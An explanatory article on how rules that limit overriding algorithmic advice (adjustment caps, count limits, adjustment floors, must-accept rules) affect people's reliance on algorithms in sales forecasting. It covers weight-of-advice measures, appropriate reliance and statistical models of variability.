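# How limits on overriding algorithmic advice affect people's reliance on it over repeated decisions

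## What it means to limit a person's authority over an algorithm's advice

Many organisations have an algorithm make a prediction and then let an employee decide what to do with it. Sales forecasting is an old and well-documented example. Statistical software extrapolates from past sales, and a demand planner, the employee responsible for the forecast, either accepts the number or changes it. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based supply chain companies and found that staff had adjusted 75% of them on average. The figure was 91% at a food manufacturer and only about 8% at a retailer, but the retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to get through each week.

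Some of these changes improved the forecasts, but many of the small ones made no real difference or made them worse, which gives a company a reason to restrict them. It can do that in several ways, which affect the planner quite differently.

### One forecast under six rules

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 units next month. The planner has heard that a supermarket may run a promotion and wants to raise the forecast to 650.

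Suppose an algorithm forecasts 600 units for a product, and a planner wants to raise the forecast to 650. If the planner must accept the algorithm's forecast, it stays at 600. An adjustment cap limits how far the final forecast can differ from the algorithm's, so with a cap of 20 units, the planner could raise it only to 620. A count limit restricts how many forecasts in a batch the planner may change. For example, the planner might be allowed to change ten products out of forty, each by any amount. They could then raise this forecast to 650 if they thought the product was worth one of the ten changes.

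An adjustment floor forbids small changes and permits large ones, the reverse of a cap. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, built one into an experimental forecasting program. They set it at 31 units for products with steady sales and 51 units for products with erratic sales. Anyone who tried a change of that size or less saw a message that the system permitted adjustments only for major factors missing from the statistical forecast. Under the 51-unit floor, the planner cannot add 50 units to the forecast of 600, but can leave it unchanged or move it by at least 52.

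A planner who is free to change the forecast sends out 650 without an explanation, while one who must give a reason can still send out any number as long as they explain it.

The table shows the errors for two possible months. The figures for one month (600, 650 and 580) are Fildes and Goodwin's example of an adjustment in the wrong direction. The other month, in which the promotion goes ahead and 710 units sell, is made up for comparison.

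| Rule | Forecast sent out | Error if 580 sell | Error if 710 sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must accept | 600 | 20 | 110 |
| Adjustment cap of 20 units | 620 | 40 | 90 |
| Count limit, a change used here | 650 | 70 | 60 |
| Count limit, the change saved for another product | 600 | 20 | 110 |
| Adjustment floor of 51 units, planner gives up | 600 | 20 | 110 |
| Adjustment floor of 51 units, planner goes higher | 652 | 72 | 58 |
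| Must give a reason | 650 | 70 | 60 |
| Free to change | 650 | 70 | 60 |

The tight rules produce the best results in the month when the planner is wrong and the worst in the month when the planner is right. A cap applies the same limit in both months. An adjustment floor is meant to block bad adjustments and allow good ones, based on company records in which large adjustments tended to improve accuracy and small ones did not. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong.

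They also calculated what a one-sided rule would have done. Excluding the retailer, the adjustments staff made cut the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned upward changes and allowed downward ones, the cut would have been more than 20 points, though Fildes and Goodwin thought such a ban unrealistic for most companies. The calculation assumes that planners under a ban would have kept making the same downward changes, but people respond to rules. In the 2011 experiment, which used 130 business students, participants who tried to make a change below the minimum size often asked for a bigger one instead. They did so about 35% of the time in ordinary months and 67% of the time in months when the only news was a rumour. Nearly four in five of those enlarged rumour adjustments failed to improve the forecast.

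Requiring a reason for each override (a final answer that rejects or changes the algorithm's output) is a milder measure, because it makes overriding more laborious without ruling it out. In an experiment by Goodwin (2000), people made better use of statistical forecasts, and forecast more accurately, when they had to record a reason for each change. Having to make an explicit request to change the forecast also helped. But the extra effort can also deter people from making corrections they ought to make. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system and were less likely to fix the wrong ones when doing so took extra work. Companies may also fail to apply such a rule in practice. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the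 four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

All six rules set the planner's *decision authority*, meaning how far a person may depart from an algorithm's output when making the final decision. Must-accept is the strictest rule and freedom to change is the loosest. The rules in between have no fixed order, because how restrictive each one is depends on the corrections the planner wants to make. For example, a planner with one big correction would prefer a count limit to a cap, but the cap would suit a planner with forty small corrections better.

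### The judge–advisor set-up

Psychologists have mostly studied advice that people are free to override. In their standard design, the judge–advisor system, one person (the judge) answers a question, receives an answer from a human or machine advisor, and then gives a final answer. The judge may copy the advice, ignore it or choose anything in between, and researchers score the result by how far the judge's answer moved towards the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and counted 20 that used a multi-step procedure of this general kind.

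People who have full control over the final decision tend to underuse advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people usually move 30–35% of the way from their own estimate to the advice, although moving halfway would generally make them more accurate when the advice comes from one randomly chosen person.

A limit on overriding restricts the final answer but doesn't change the first answer or the advice. If the planner's own estimate was 650 and the algorithm's is 600, a cap of 20 units forces the planner to move at least 30 of the 50 units toward the advice. Under a must-accept rule, the final answer always equals the advice, so it carries no information about the planner's opinion. A count limit links decisions that would be separate in the ordinary design, because a planner allowed ten changes has to weigh this product against all the others, including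 ones that haven't come up yet.

### Uptake, reliance and trust

*Reliance* is how far a person's final answer follows the advice on a given decision. *Uptake* is the choice to use the algorithm at all, which people make before they start or between decisions. One can be high while the other is low. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on price setting, participants kept adopting an algorithm and then frequently overrode the prices it recommended. In a medical trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult the chatbot ChatGPT-4o if they wanted. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. That figure measures uptake, not how far the doctors then followed the chatbot's suggestions.

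Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but other factors also affect whether they do, such as having no time to switch it on or finding that it takes more effort than it saves. A rule about overrides is another such factor, and a strong one. As Raees and Papangelis note, someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

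People's reliance on advice can differ from their trust in it, even when no rule limits overrides. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, describes students who trusted their human instructors more than AI but turned to the AI more, partly because asking it was socially easier. So if a company tightens its override rule and its planners' numbers move closer to the software's, that change alone doesn't show whether the planners trust the software.

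It also hasn't learned whether the change is an improvement. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is better than one's own judgment and departing from it when it is worse. The planner who sends out 600 units relies appropriately if 580 sell that month and inappropriately if 710 sell.

### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Whether a company would want to limit overrides depends largely on which mistake it expects its staff to make.

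*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the available human judgment. Errors seem to trigger it. In a forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, summarised in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, one visible mistake significantly reduced reliance on an algorithm's advice, while a similar mistake by a human advisor had little effect. People often use the term to mean a general dislike of algorithms. Logg and colleagues object to this, noting that in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that made the idea famous, people who had not seen the algorithm err chose it more often than a human forecast.

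Logg and colleagues call the opposite tendency, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, *algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164). On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm and 30% if they believed it came from other people. The effect shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, a situation much closer to the planner's.

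*Automation bias* is over-reliance on automated advice, including advice that is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the six cases. Doctors who received those suggestions averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors. The errors lowered scores even though all the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore the chatbot. A chatbot that writes fluent diagnoses is a very different advisor from software that extrapolates sales, so the size of this effect is weak evidence about demand planners.

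Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that algorithm aversion and automation bias are only partly opposites. A person with strong automation bias can't also be averse, but a person can have neither. A cap on overrides pushes people towards the algorithm whether or not they are averse to it. This may help an averse planner, but it stops a well-calibrated planner from making a large correction when one is needed.

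### Silver's "system restrictiveness"

Limits of this kind had a name by the late 1980s. Researchers at the time usually described decision support systems, software that helps managers work through a decision, as widening what a manager could do. Silver (1988), in *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, observed that they also narrow it, because a manager who relies on a particular system can decide only in the ways that system makes possible. Silver called this property *restrictiveness* and suggested that designers could choose it on purpose.

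Limits can apply to more than the final decision. Goodwin and colleagues give examples from forecasting, where a program might leave out complicated models or keep the setting for how strongly a forecast reacts to the latest sales within a safe range. A planner could still change the final number in both cases. Caps, count limits and floors restrict only that last step.

Silver (2008), in *On the Design Features of Decision Support Systems*, pairs restrictiveness with *decisional guidance*, which steers people without removing any of their options. The 2011 forecasting experiment included a group that got guidance instead of a floor. When these students tried to adjust a forecast for a period without a promotion, a message asked whether they were sure and warned that the change would probably reduce accuracy. They still made the change more than 77% of the time.

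Silver argues that how restrictive a system seems depends partly on the user. When Silver had people rank three systems from most to least restrictive, the rankings broadly agreed but still differed substantially. The same 20-unit cap may therefore frustrate one planner every day while another hardly notices it. Silver also warns that a restriction must not put people off using the system. In the 2011 experiment, however, students rated the program with the floor as more acceptable to company forecasters than the one with the polite warnings (3.35 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). This is weak evidence, because the students were guessing what professionals would accept and none of them had the option of abandoning the program.

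### Three outcomes

A limit on overriding can change whether people use an algorithm, since they may adopt or drop it depending on how much say they keep. It can also change a person's *average reliance*, which is how closely they follow the advice over a whole series of decisions, and their *reliance variability*, which is how much their reliance differs from one decision to the next.

Variability within one person is easy to confuse with differences between people. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2007), in *The process of using a forecasting support system*, traced how individuals used an experimental program. They found that strategies varied widely between users, but each user was very consistent from one task to the next. A group average would therefore describe hardly any of the users.

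Two hypothetical planners show why average reliance and variability need separate attention. Each makes ten forecasts, and each time their own estimate is 50 units away from the algorithm's. Planner A always moves halfway to the algorithm's forecast. Planner B accepts five of the algorithm's forecasts in full and rejects the other five. Both have an average reliance of 50%, but only B's reliance varies, from 0% to 100%. If adjustments to the algorithm's forecast are capped at 25 units, A can continue as before. B's five rejections become halfway moves, which raises B's average reliance to 75% and halves the range. If the planners may instead change only five forecasts, B can continue as before, but A has to accept five forecasts in full. A's average reliance also rises to 75%, but it now varies between forecasts. These calculations assume that both planners keep their old habits wherever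 the rule allows, which the students who responded to a ban on small adjustments by making larger ones did not do.

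## How reliance is measured across a series of predictions

Planners A and B were easy to score because the example gave three numbers for every forecast: the planner's own estimate, the algorithm's forecast and the number the planner finally sent out. Psychologists collect the same three numbers with the judge–advisor procedure. They usually combine them into the *weight of advice* (WOA), the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

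WOA = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first answers 60, sees advice of 40 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice (WOA) of 0.5. Their WOA would be 0 if they stayed at 60 and 1 if they changed their answer to 40.

In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) trace the index to a 1997 study by Harvey and Fischer, in which people estimated the number of infected cattle in Britain and mostly moved only 20–30% of the way towards other people's advice. Pálfi and colleagues gave family doctors descriptions of hypothetical patients and asked them to estimate each patient's risk of bowel cancer, then showed them the estimate from QCancer, a statistical risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave about equal weight to their own judgment and the calculator's estimate.

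WOA is a relative measure. A doctor who goes from 4% to 6% after seeing an estimate of 8% has a WOA of 0.5. So does a doctor who goes from 20% to 40% after seeing 60%, although that change is ten times as large. WOA is therefore useful for comparing cases of different sizes, but dividing by the distance between the initial estimate and the advice also causes most of its problems.

### Where the ratio breaks down

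WOA is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are very close, small changes in the answer can produce large positive or negative values. For example, if a person first answers 41 and then sees advice of 40, a final answer of 43 gives a WOA of −2, while a final answer of 38 gives a WOA of 3.

When advice is close to a person's initial estimate, WOA can also vary widely even if the person means to rely on the advice equally each time. For example, someone may always mean to move halfway toward the advice but often be off by 2 units, perhaps from rounding. That error changes WOA by 0.1 when the advice is 20 units from the initial estimate, and by 1 when it is 2 units away.

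A person may deliberately move past the advice (a value above 1) because it convinces them that their first answer was badly wrong, or away from it (a value below 0) because it reminds them of something the advisor missed. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, note that such values make up less than 5% of cases. They follow the common practice of truncating them, counting anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. Truncation can distort the spread even when it doesn't change the average. For example, values of −0.4, 0.5 and 1.4 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Truncated to 0, 0.5 and 1, they have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5.

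A WOA of 0 also doesn't prove that the advice had no effect. Schultze and his colleagues asked 27 students to estimate distances between European capitals, then showed them advice that a computer had made by raising or lowering each student's answer by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest to their first answer, students kept that answer about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. They had used the advice as confirmation, which WOA doesn't measure.

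### Two averages from the same forecasts

How researchers combine WOAs into one figure can matter even more than how they treat unusual values. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play city managers in an online game. In each round, the players forecast a quantity such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw a recommendation and could then revise their forecast. The researchers fixed the recommendations beforehand, rather than generating them with a live AI system, and labelled them as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

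Liu and Sinchaisri summarised the players' reliance in two ways:

| Label on the advice | Pooled weight | Average WOA |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The pooled weights put enterprise AI first, while the averages put it last.

The researchers calculated the average by working out WOA for each round, averaging each player's rounds and then averaging across players. For the pooled weight, they fitted a single number to all the revisions at once. They multiplied this number by the gap between each first answer and the advice to predict how far the player would move, and chose the value that minimised the total squared error. The pooled weight is therefore an average of the same WOAs in which each round counts in proportion to the square of its gap.

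Averaging a player's rounds and pooling them in one fit can give very different measures of reliance. For example, if they move 10% of the way across a gap of 10 units and 70% of the way across a gap of 100, the plain average is 0.40. The pooled fit gives a weight of 0.69 because it counts the wide gap a hundred times as much as the narrow one.

The difference must come from the squared gaps, with players moving proportionally further when the advice was far from their first answer. For the averages, Liu and Sinchaisri left out rounds with gaps below 5 units and truncated the rest, but they got similar results with other minimum gaps, with and without truncation. Enterprise AI stayed at 0.38 or 0.39, personal AI at 0.41 and the human expert between 0.42 and 0.45. Averaging by player first also makes no difference for the two AI labels, because every player had exactly two rounds with each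 and none of those rounds dropped out.

This seems inconsistent with the results of Schultze and colleagues, whose students gave gradually less weight to advice as it got very far from their own first answers. But in that experiment a computer set the gap between the advice and the student's first answer, regardless of how good that answer was. In the city game, a wide gap may often have meant that the player had guessed wildly, and someone who knows they are guessing has good reason to move toward the advice.

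Neither column is good evidence that people prefer one source to another. The uncertainty ranges around the pooled weights overlap heavily, the differences between the averages are small enough to be due to chance, and each label came with different forecasting tasks in a fixed order. The average describes a typical decision, while the pooled weight mostly describes the big disagreements. A study of adjustment caps should report both, because a cap restricts people most when they disagree strongly with the algorithm.

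Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose dropping the ratio and predicting the final answer directly. Their model multiplies the advice by a weight, multiplies the first answer by one minus that weight, and adds the two together with an error term. The weight is a general average adjusted for each person and each question. Because the model doesn't divide by the gap between the first answer and the advice, advice close to the first answer can't produce absurd values, though wide gaps still count for more than narrow ones.

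Rebholz (2023) used this method on data from one of Logg and colleagues' experiments. Laypeople gave more weight to an algorithm than to other people, in line with the original finding. Experts gave the two about the same weight and took less advice overall.

### Distance, agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the distance between the final answer and the advice, which, unlike WOA, doesn't require a first answer. But it can be badly misleading. If the advice is 40, one person might start at 43 and stay there after seeing it, while another starts at 60 and moves to 45. The first person ends up closer to the advice (3 units against 5) despite ignoring it, even though the second moved three quarters of the way toward it.

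When the answer is a category, such as yes or no, researchers often measure the *agreement rate*, which is how often a person's final answer matches the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines the *switch rate* as how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

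A high agreement rate can come from people who would have given the same answers without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes every case in which the first answer already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just agreed with it. For the same reason, it makes sense to calculate the switch rate only over disagreements. Someone who disagrees with an AI in 40 cases out of 100 and switches to its answer in 24 of them has a switch rate of 24% over all cases but 60% over the disagreements.

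### When nobody records a first answer

A demand planner normally sees the software's forecast before forming a view. If the planner then sends out 600 units, as the software forecast, they might have expected 600 all along, or they might have expected 700 and changed their mind. The records are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the planner relied on the software. Experiments that show the advice together with the question have the same problem, and Raees and Papangelis counted four studies that used this design.

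Researchers can sometimes fill the gap with a *cognitive model*, a set of equations for how a person arrives at an answer. Participants answer some questions with the AI's help and some without it. The unaided answers indicate how skilled each person is and how hard each question is. From these the researchers estimate the chance that a particular person would have got a particular question right alone. They then assume that people who already agree with the AI keep their answer, and that people who disagree switch to the AI's answer with some probability. When the AI is right, this gives:

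chance of a correct final answer = chance alone + (1 − chance alone) × chance of switching

Suppose a person would get 60% of a set of questions right alone, and gets 80% right when an AI gives correct advice. The extra 20 points must come from the 40% of questions the person would have got wrong, so the chance of switching to the AI's answer on those questions is one half. The person agrees with the AI on 80% of all the questions, but relies on it in only 50% of the cases where its advice could make a difference. A fuller model lets the chance of switching depend on how confident the person and the AI each are.

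The accuracy of this answer depends on the estimate of what people would have done alone. If people think less hard when an AI is there to help, and only 50% of their own answers would have been right, the same 80% implies a 60% chance of switching.

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice avoids this guesswork, but it changes the task. People who know that advice is coming may give a rough guess and then move away from it easily. They may also feel committed to an answer they have written down and revise it less. A laboratory WOA is therefore an uncertain measure of how much a planner relies on a forecast that is already on the screen.

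### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

None of these measures shows whether people relied on the algorithm at the right times. Two popular measures that do are *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR), which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues. Among cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, RAIR is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Among cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, RSR is the share in which the person kept their answer. Both would be 1 for someone who always chose correctly.

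Here is a made-up record of 100 yes-or-no decisions by one person:

| First answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer matches the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 |

RAIR is 15 out of 25, or 0.60, and RSR is 6 out of 15, or 0.40. This person switches in 60% of disagreements whether the AI is right or wrong, which is no better than switching at random 60% of the time. Whenever RAIR and RSR add up to 1, the person has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. If a new rule raised the switch rate to 80% in both cases, RAIR would rise to 0.80 and RSR would fall to 0.20, and a company that looked only at RAIR would wrongly conclude that the rule had improved its staff's judgment.

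An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. It would include the 10 cases in which the person independently made the same mistake as the AI, whereas RAIR and RSR exclude them.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to judging reliance by who turned out to be right, which is that a good decision can have an unlucky result. By that standard, the planner made a mistake by accepting 600 in the month when 710 sold, but accepting 600 was a good decision if nothing the planner could have known pointed to 710.

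They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. The person in the table follows it in 24 of 40 disagreements, or 60%. The *appropriate* level is the one a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose, given the same information and the same two recommendations. A person over-relies if their level is above the appropriate one and under-relies if it is below.

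In the example, that level depends on what information was available. Suppose 24 of the 40 disagreements concern ordinary products, and the AI is right in 21 of them. The other 16 concern products on promotion, and the AI is right in only 4. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI on ordinary products and the human on promotions, and would get 33 of the 40 disagreements and 83 of all 100 decisions right.

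The rational decision-maker also follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, so the person in the table has the appropriate reliance level. But they get only 71 decisions right, fewer than the AI alone (75), because they follow it in the wrong cases.

Guo and her colleagues separate these two sources of failure. *Reliance loss*, which is zero in this example, is what a rational decision-maker would lose by having to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. *Discrimination loss* is the remaining 12 decisions, lost by failing to pick out the cases where the AI is better. They then divide each loss by the most that combining human and AI could gain over the better of the two alone. That maximum is 8 decisions here (83 minus 75), so the discrimination loss is 1.5. When they applied the method to three published experiments, they found losses that the original interpretations had not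 accounted for.

A count limit of 8 overrides across the 40 disagreements would push both decision-makers above the appropriate reliance level, but it would affect their accuracy differently. The rational decision-maker would use all 8 overrides on promotions and expect to get 79 decisions right instead of 83. The person who can't tell the cases apart would expect to get 73 right instead of 71.

A drawback of Guo and her colleagues' approach is that the decision-maker has to choose either the human's recommendation or the AI's. This doesn't describe a planner who settles on a number between the two, whether halfway or at the limit set by a cap. WOA remains the more natural starting point for numerical forecasts.

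### Measuring variability within one person

The obvious measure of *reliance variability* is the standard deviation of one person's WOA over a series of decisions. Planner A, who always moved halfway to the forecast, scores 0. Planner B, who accepted five forecasts and rejected five, scores about 0.53.

Researchers need to do this for each person separately before they average, or differences between people will pass for changes within them.

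In part of the city game, the group average hid a split between players. Each player had two rounds in which they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's advice. Players saw the advice in 50.7% of these rounds. Liu and Sinchaisri calculate that if every player had had the same independent chance each time, about 34 of the 69 would have seen it exactly once. Only 12 did, while 28 never saw it and 29 saw it both times. These figures measure uptake, not WOA, but an average WOA can hide the same kind of split.

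Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and found that machine advice made different people's revised estimates more alike, but this doesn't show whether each person's reliance became steadier. Their paper, *(De)Noise*, also cites research on inconsistency within a single expert, including a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples twice and their two sets of judgments had a correlation of only 0.61.

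Repeating a case is the clearest way to detect erratic behaviour. If someone gets the same question and advice twice and doesn't remember the first time, differences between cases can't explain any change in reliance. Most studies of reliance use a new case each time, so some of the variation they find may be a sensible response to those differences.

Take two people who both have WOAs of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. One gives the advice little weight on easy cases and a lot on hard ones. The other's changes follow no pattern. Both have a standard deviation of 0.35, but only one of them is erratic. (The first person's pattern is a good one only if the algorithm really does have a bigger advantage on hard cases, which someone would have to check.)

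WOA also varies with the distance between the advice and the person's initial estimate. In the experiment with European capitals, average WOA was low for very close advice, rose steeply as the distance increased and then slowly declined. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in food, produced the same pattern. Even a person who followed that curve perfectly would have a variable WOA in any study that mixed near and far advice.

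A *mixed-effects location-scale model* can separate these things. It is a pair of equations, one for a person's average reliance (the location) and one for how much that person varies around it (the scale):

WOA on a decision = group average + this person's usual difference from it + effect of the case + leftover

log of the leftover's standard deviation = group level + this person's usual difference from it + effect of the case

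The leftover has an average of zero, and the logarithm only ensures that the standard deviation can't be negative. The first equation includes difficulty, distance and the algorithm's stated confidence as features of the case. Difficulty then explains all the variation for the person who relies on advice in hard cases, so the leftover falls to zero, but it stays as large as before for the person with no pattern. "Unexplained variation" is the safest name for the leftover, because it may include responses to something the researchers didn't measure.

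The second equation should also include features of the case. The most important is the distance between the advice and the person's initial estimate, because a slip of 2 units has a large effect on WOA when the two are close. The model also estimates whether people who rely more on advice on average tend to vary more or less in their reliance. Rebholz's proposed regression includes an equation similar to the first but does not estimate each person's spread separately.

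One could instead calculate each person's mean and standard deviation by hand and compare them, but a standard deviation from a few decisions is very unreliable. Even if the WOAs follow a bell curve, it will typically be off by about a quarter with ten decisions and about a tenth with fifty. The city game had two rounds for each single source of advice, far too few to estimate an individual's variability. A location-scale model allows for this by pulling extreme estimates towards the group when a person has made few decisions. Researchers can test an override rule by adding it to both equations and seeing whether it changes the average, the spread or both.

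### What a cap does by arithmetic alone

A cap on adjustments rules out some values of weight of advice (WOA), which alone can change its average and variability. Analyzing capped responses as if they were free choices will therefore give wrong results, even with a good statistical model.

If a person's first answer is 60, the advice is 40, and the cap lets the final answer differ from the advice by at most 5 units, the final answer has to be between 35 and 45. Even a person who wants to stay as close as possible to 60 has to move to 45. That is 15 of the 20 units between the first answer and the advice, so their weight on advice (WOA) can't be below 0.75.

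Now take a person who faces this situation three times and wants to rely on the advice to a different degree each time:

| Answer the person wants | WOA they want | Answer under the cap | WOA recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.2 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 42 | 0.9 | 42 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 45 | 0.75 |
| **Mean** | **0.53** | | **0.80** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.35** | | **0.09** |

A cap on how far people can adjust an algorithm's predictions can make a person's measured reliance much higher and steadier, even if they haven't changed their mind about anything. Comparing average adjustments under different caps has the same problem, since a tight cap keeps adjustments small whatever people think of the algorithm.

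The lowest possible WOA is 1 minus the ratio of the cap to the distance between the first answer and the advice. With a cap of 5, it is 0.5 at a distance of 10, 0.75 at 20 and 0.9 at 50. At a distance of 5 it is 0, so the person can keep their first answer. If the first answer was 43 and the advice was 40, a cap of 5 doesn't restrict anyone who wants a final answer between the two. A study barely tests the cap if most first answers are this close to the advice.

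Because the minimum WOA depends on the distance between the first answer and the advice, a cap can also make reliance look more variable. Without a cap, someone who never wants to take any advice would have a WOA of 0 every time and a standard deviation of 0. Under a cap of 5, with advice at distances of 4, 10, 20 and 50, their WOAs would be 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The mean would rise to 0.54 and the standard deviation to 0.39. Researchers therefore need to check how far the first answers were from the advice before assuming that a cap biases variability downwards.

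Under a must-accept rule, WOA is always 1 and its standard deviation is 0, as long as the first answer and the advice differ. An adjustment floor makes some WOA values impossible. If it forbids changes of 5 units or less to the advice of 40, a person whose first answer was 60 and who now wants 42 has to choose between accepting 40 (a WOA of 1) and answering above 45 (a WOA below 0.75).

### How to see past the cap

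The most direct remedy is to ask people, before the cap applies, what answer they would give without it. Researchers can then calculate a desired WOA as well as an actual one. People may exaggerate when their desired answer has no consequences, but researchers can discourage this by letting that answer count in a few randomly chosen rounds.

If nobody recorded the answers people wanted to give, a censored-data model can partly make up for it. When 0.75 was the lowest WOA allowed, the model treats a recorded 0.75 as a desired WOA of 0.75 or less. The two location-scale equations then describe the reliance people wanted, and the model applies the limit afterwards. This works well when people often stay inside the limit. If they are nearly always at its edge, the data contain little information about how much further they would have gone, and the estimate depends heavily on the bell curve that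 the model assumes.

The model also assumes that people who want to go past the limit will stop there, but they may not. In Goodwin and colleagues' experiment, students who ran into a minimum adjustment often asked for a larger change than they had first wanted. Someone who runs into a maximum could just as easily lose interest and accept the algorithm's answer unchanged.

A simpler check is to have a second group make predictions without a cap, then apply the cap to their answers afterwards, as in the table above. This shows what the cap would do if it didn't change how people made their predictions. If the answers from the group that actually had the cap look the same, the limit on allowed answers is enough to explain the result.

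Reporting how much of the permitted adjustment people use also helps. With advice of 40 and a cap of 5, a final answer of 45 uses all of it and 42 uses 40%. This measure can mislead when the first answer is already within the cap. A person who starts at 43 and stays there has ignored the advice completely but used only 60% of the permitted adjustment. Dividing by the distance from the advice to the first answer, whenever that is smaller than the cap, gives 100% instead.

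To find out whether a cap has a lasting effect, researchers have to lift it and keep recording. If the person in the table goes back to a mean WOA of 0.53, the cap only limited their answers while it applied. They have probably changed how they use the advice if their mean stays near 0.80 without the cap. Researchers also need a comparison group that saw the same cases but never had a cap, because people also change their reliance as they learn how accurate an algorithm is.

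## Theories of when limiting human discretion should help or harm

A planner who raises a forecast may know something the software doesn't, may be habitually optimistic, or may have no particular reason. Most adjustments probably mix knowledge, bias and random error. Limiting overrides removes some of each, so whether it improves forecasts depends on their proportions.

### A simple model of an adjustment

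Suppose the planner's preferred adjustment has three parts:

adjustment = s + b + n

Here s is the correction the forecast needs, b is a constant bias, such as always being 20 units too high, and n is noise that averages out to zero. Actual sales equal the algorithm's forecast plus s plus u, where u is whatever nobody could have predicted.

If the planner changes nothing, the forecast misses by s + u. If the planner adjusts freely, s cancels out and the miss is u − b − n. Squaring the misses and averaging them gives:

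expected squared error with no changes = variance of s + variance of u

expected squared error with free adjustment = b² + variance of n + variance of u

The variance of u is the same in both lines, so free adjustment lowers the expected squared error only if the variance of s is greater than b² plus the variance of n. For example, if the needed corrections have a standard deviation of 30 units, their variance is 900. For a planner with a bias of 20 and noise with a standard deviation of 15, b² plus the variance of n is 400 + 225 = 625, so the company should let this planner adjust. If the noise has a standard deviation of 25 instead, the sum is 1,025 and the company would do better to ban changes.

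This result depends on several assumptions. The algorithm must not run systematically high or low (if it does, the square of its average error goes on the same side as the variance of s). The unpredictable part must be unrelated to the planner's noise. Errors must cost the company in proportion to their square, and equally in both directions, which is doubtful for a shop that sells fresh fish. The least safe assumption is that the planner wants the same adjustments under every rule.

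A planner who fails the test may still know something useful. Suppose the company applies only a fraction of each adjustment. If the noise is unrelated to the needed correction, the best fraction is the variance of s divided by the sum of all three terms. For the noisier planner, that is 900/1,925, or about 47%. Leaving out u, the expected squared error is about 479, compared with 900 if the company allows no adjustments and 1,025 if it applies them in full. So averaging the planner's number with the software's can be more accurate than either banning adjustments or applying them in full.

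### Which adjustments are wrong

The variances show whether adjustments help overall, but a cap or a floor treats large and small adjustments differently. Suppose two planners each make small adjustments of 4 units 90% of the time and large ones of 20 units the other 10%. The first planner's small adjustments are exactly the corrections needed, but the large ones are made when the forecast needed no change. The reverse is true of the second planner.

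The table shows the average squared error that each rule adds to the unavoidable error. An adjustment cap of 5 reduces larger changes to 5, and an adjustment floor blocks changes of 5 or less.

| Rule | Small corrections, large mistakes | Small mistakes, large corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 40 | 14.4 |
| No changes | 14.4 | 40 |
| Adjustment cap of 5 | 2.5 | 36.9 |
| Adjustment floor at 5 | 54.4 | 0 |

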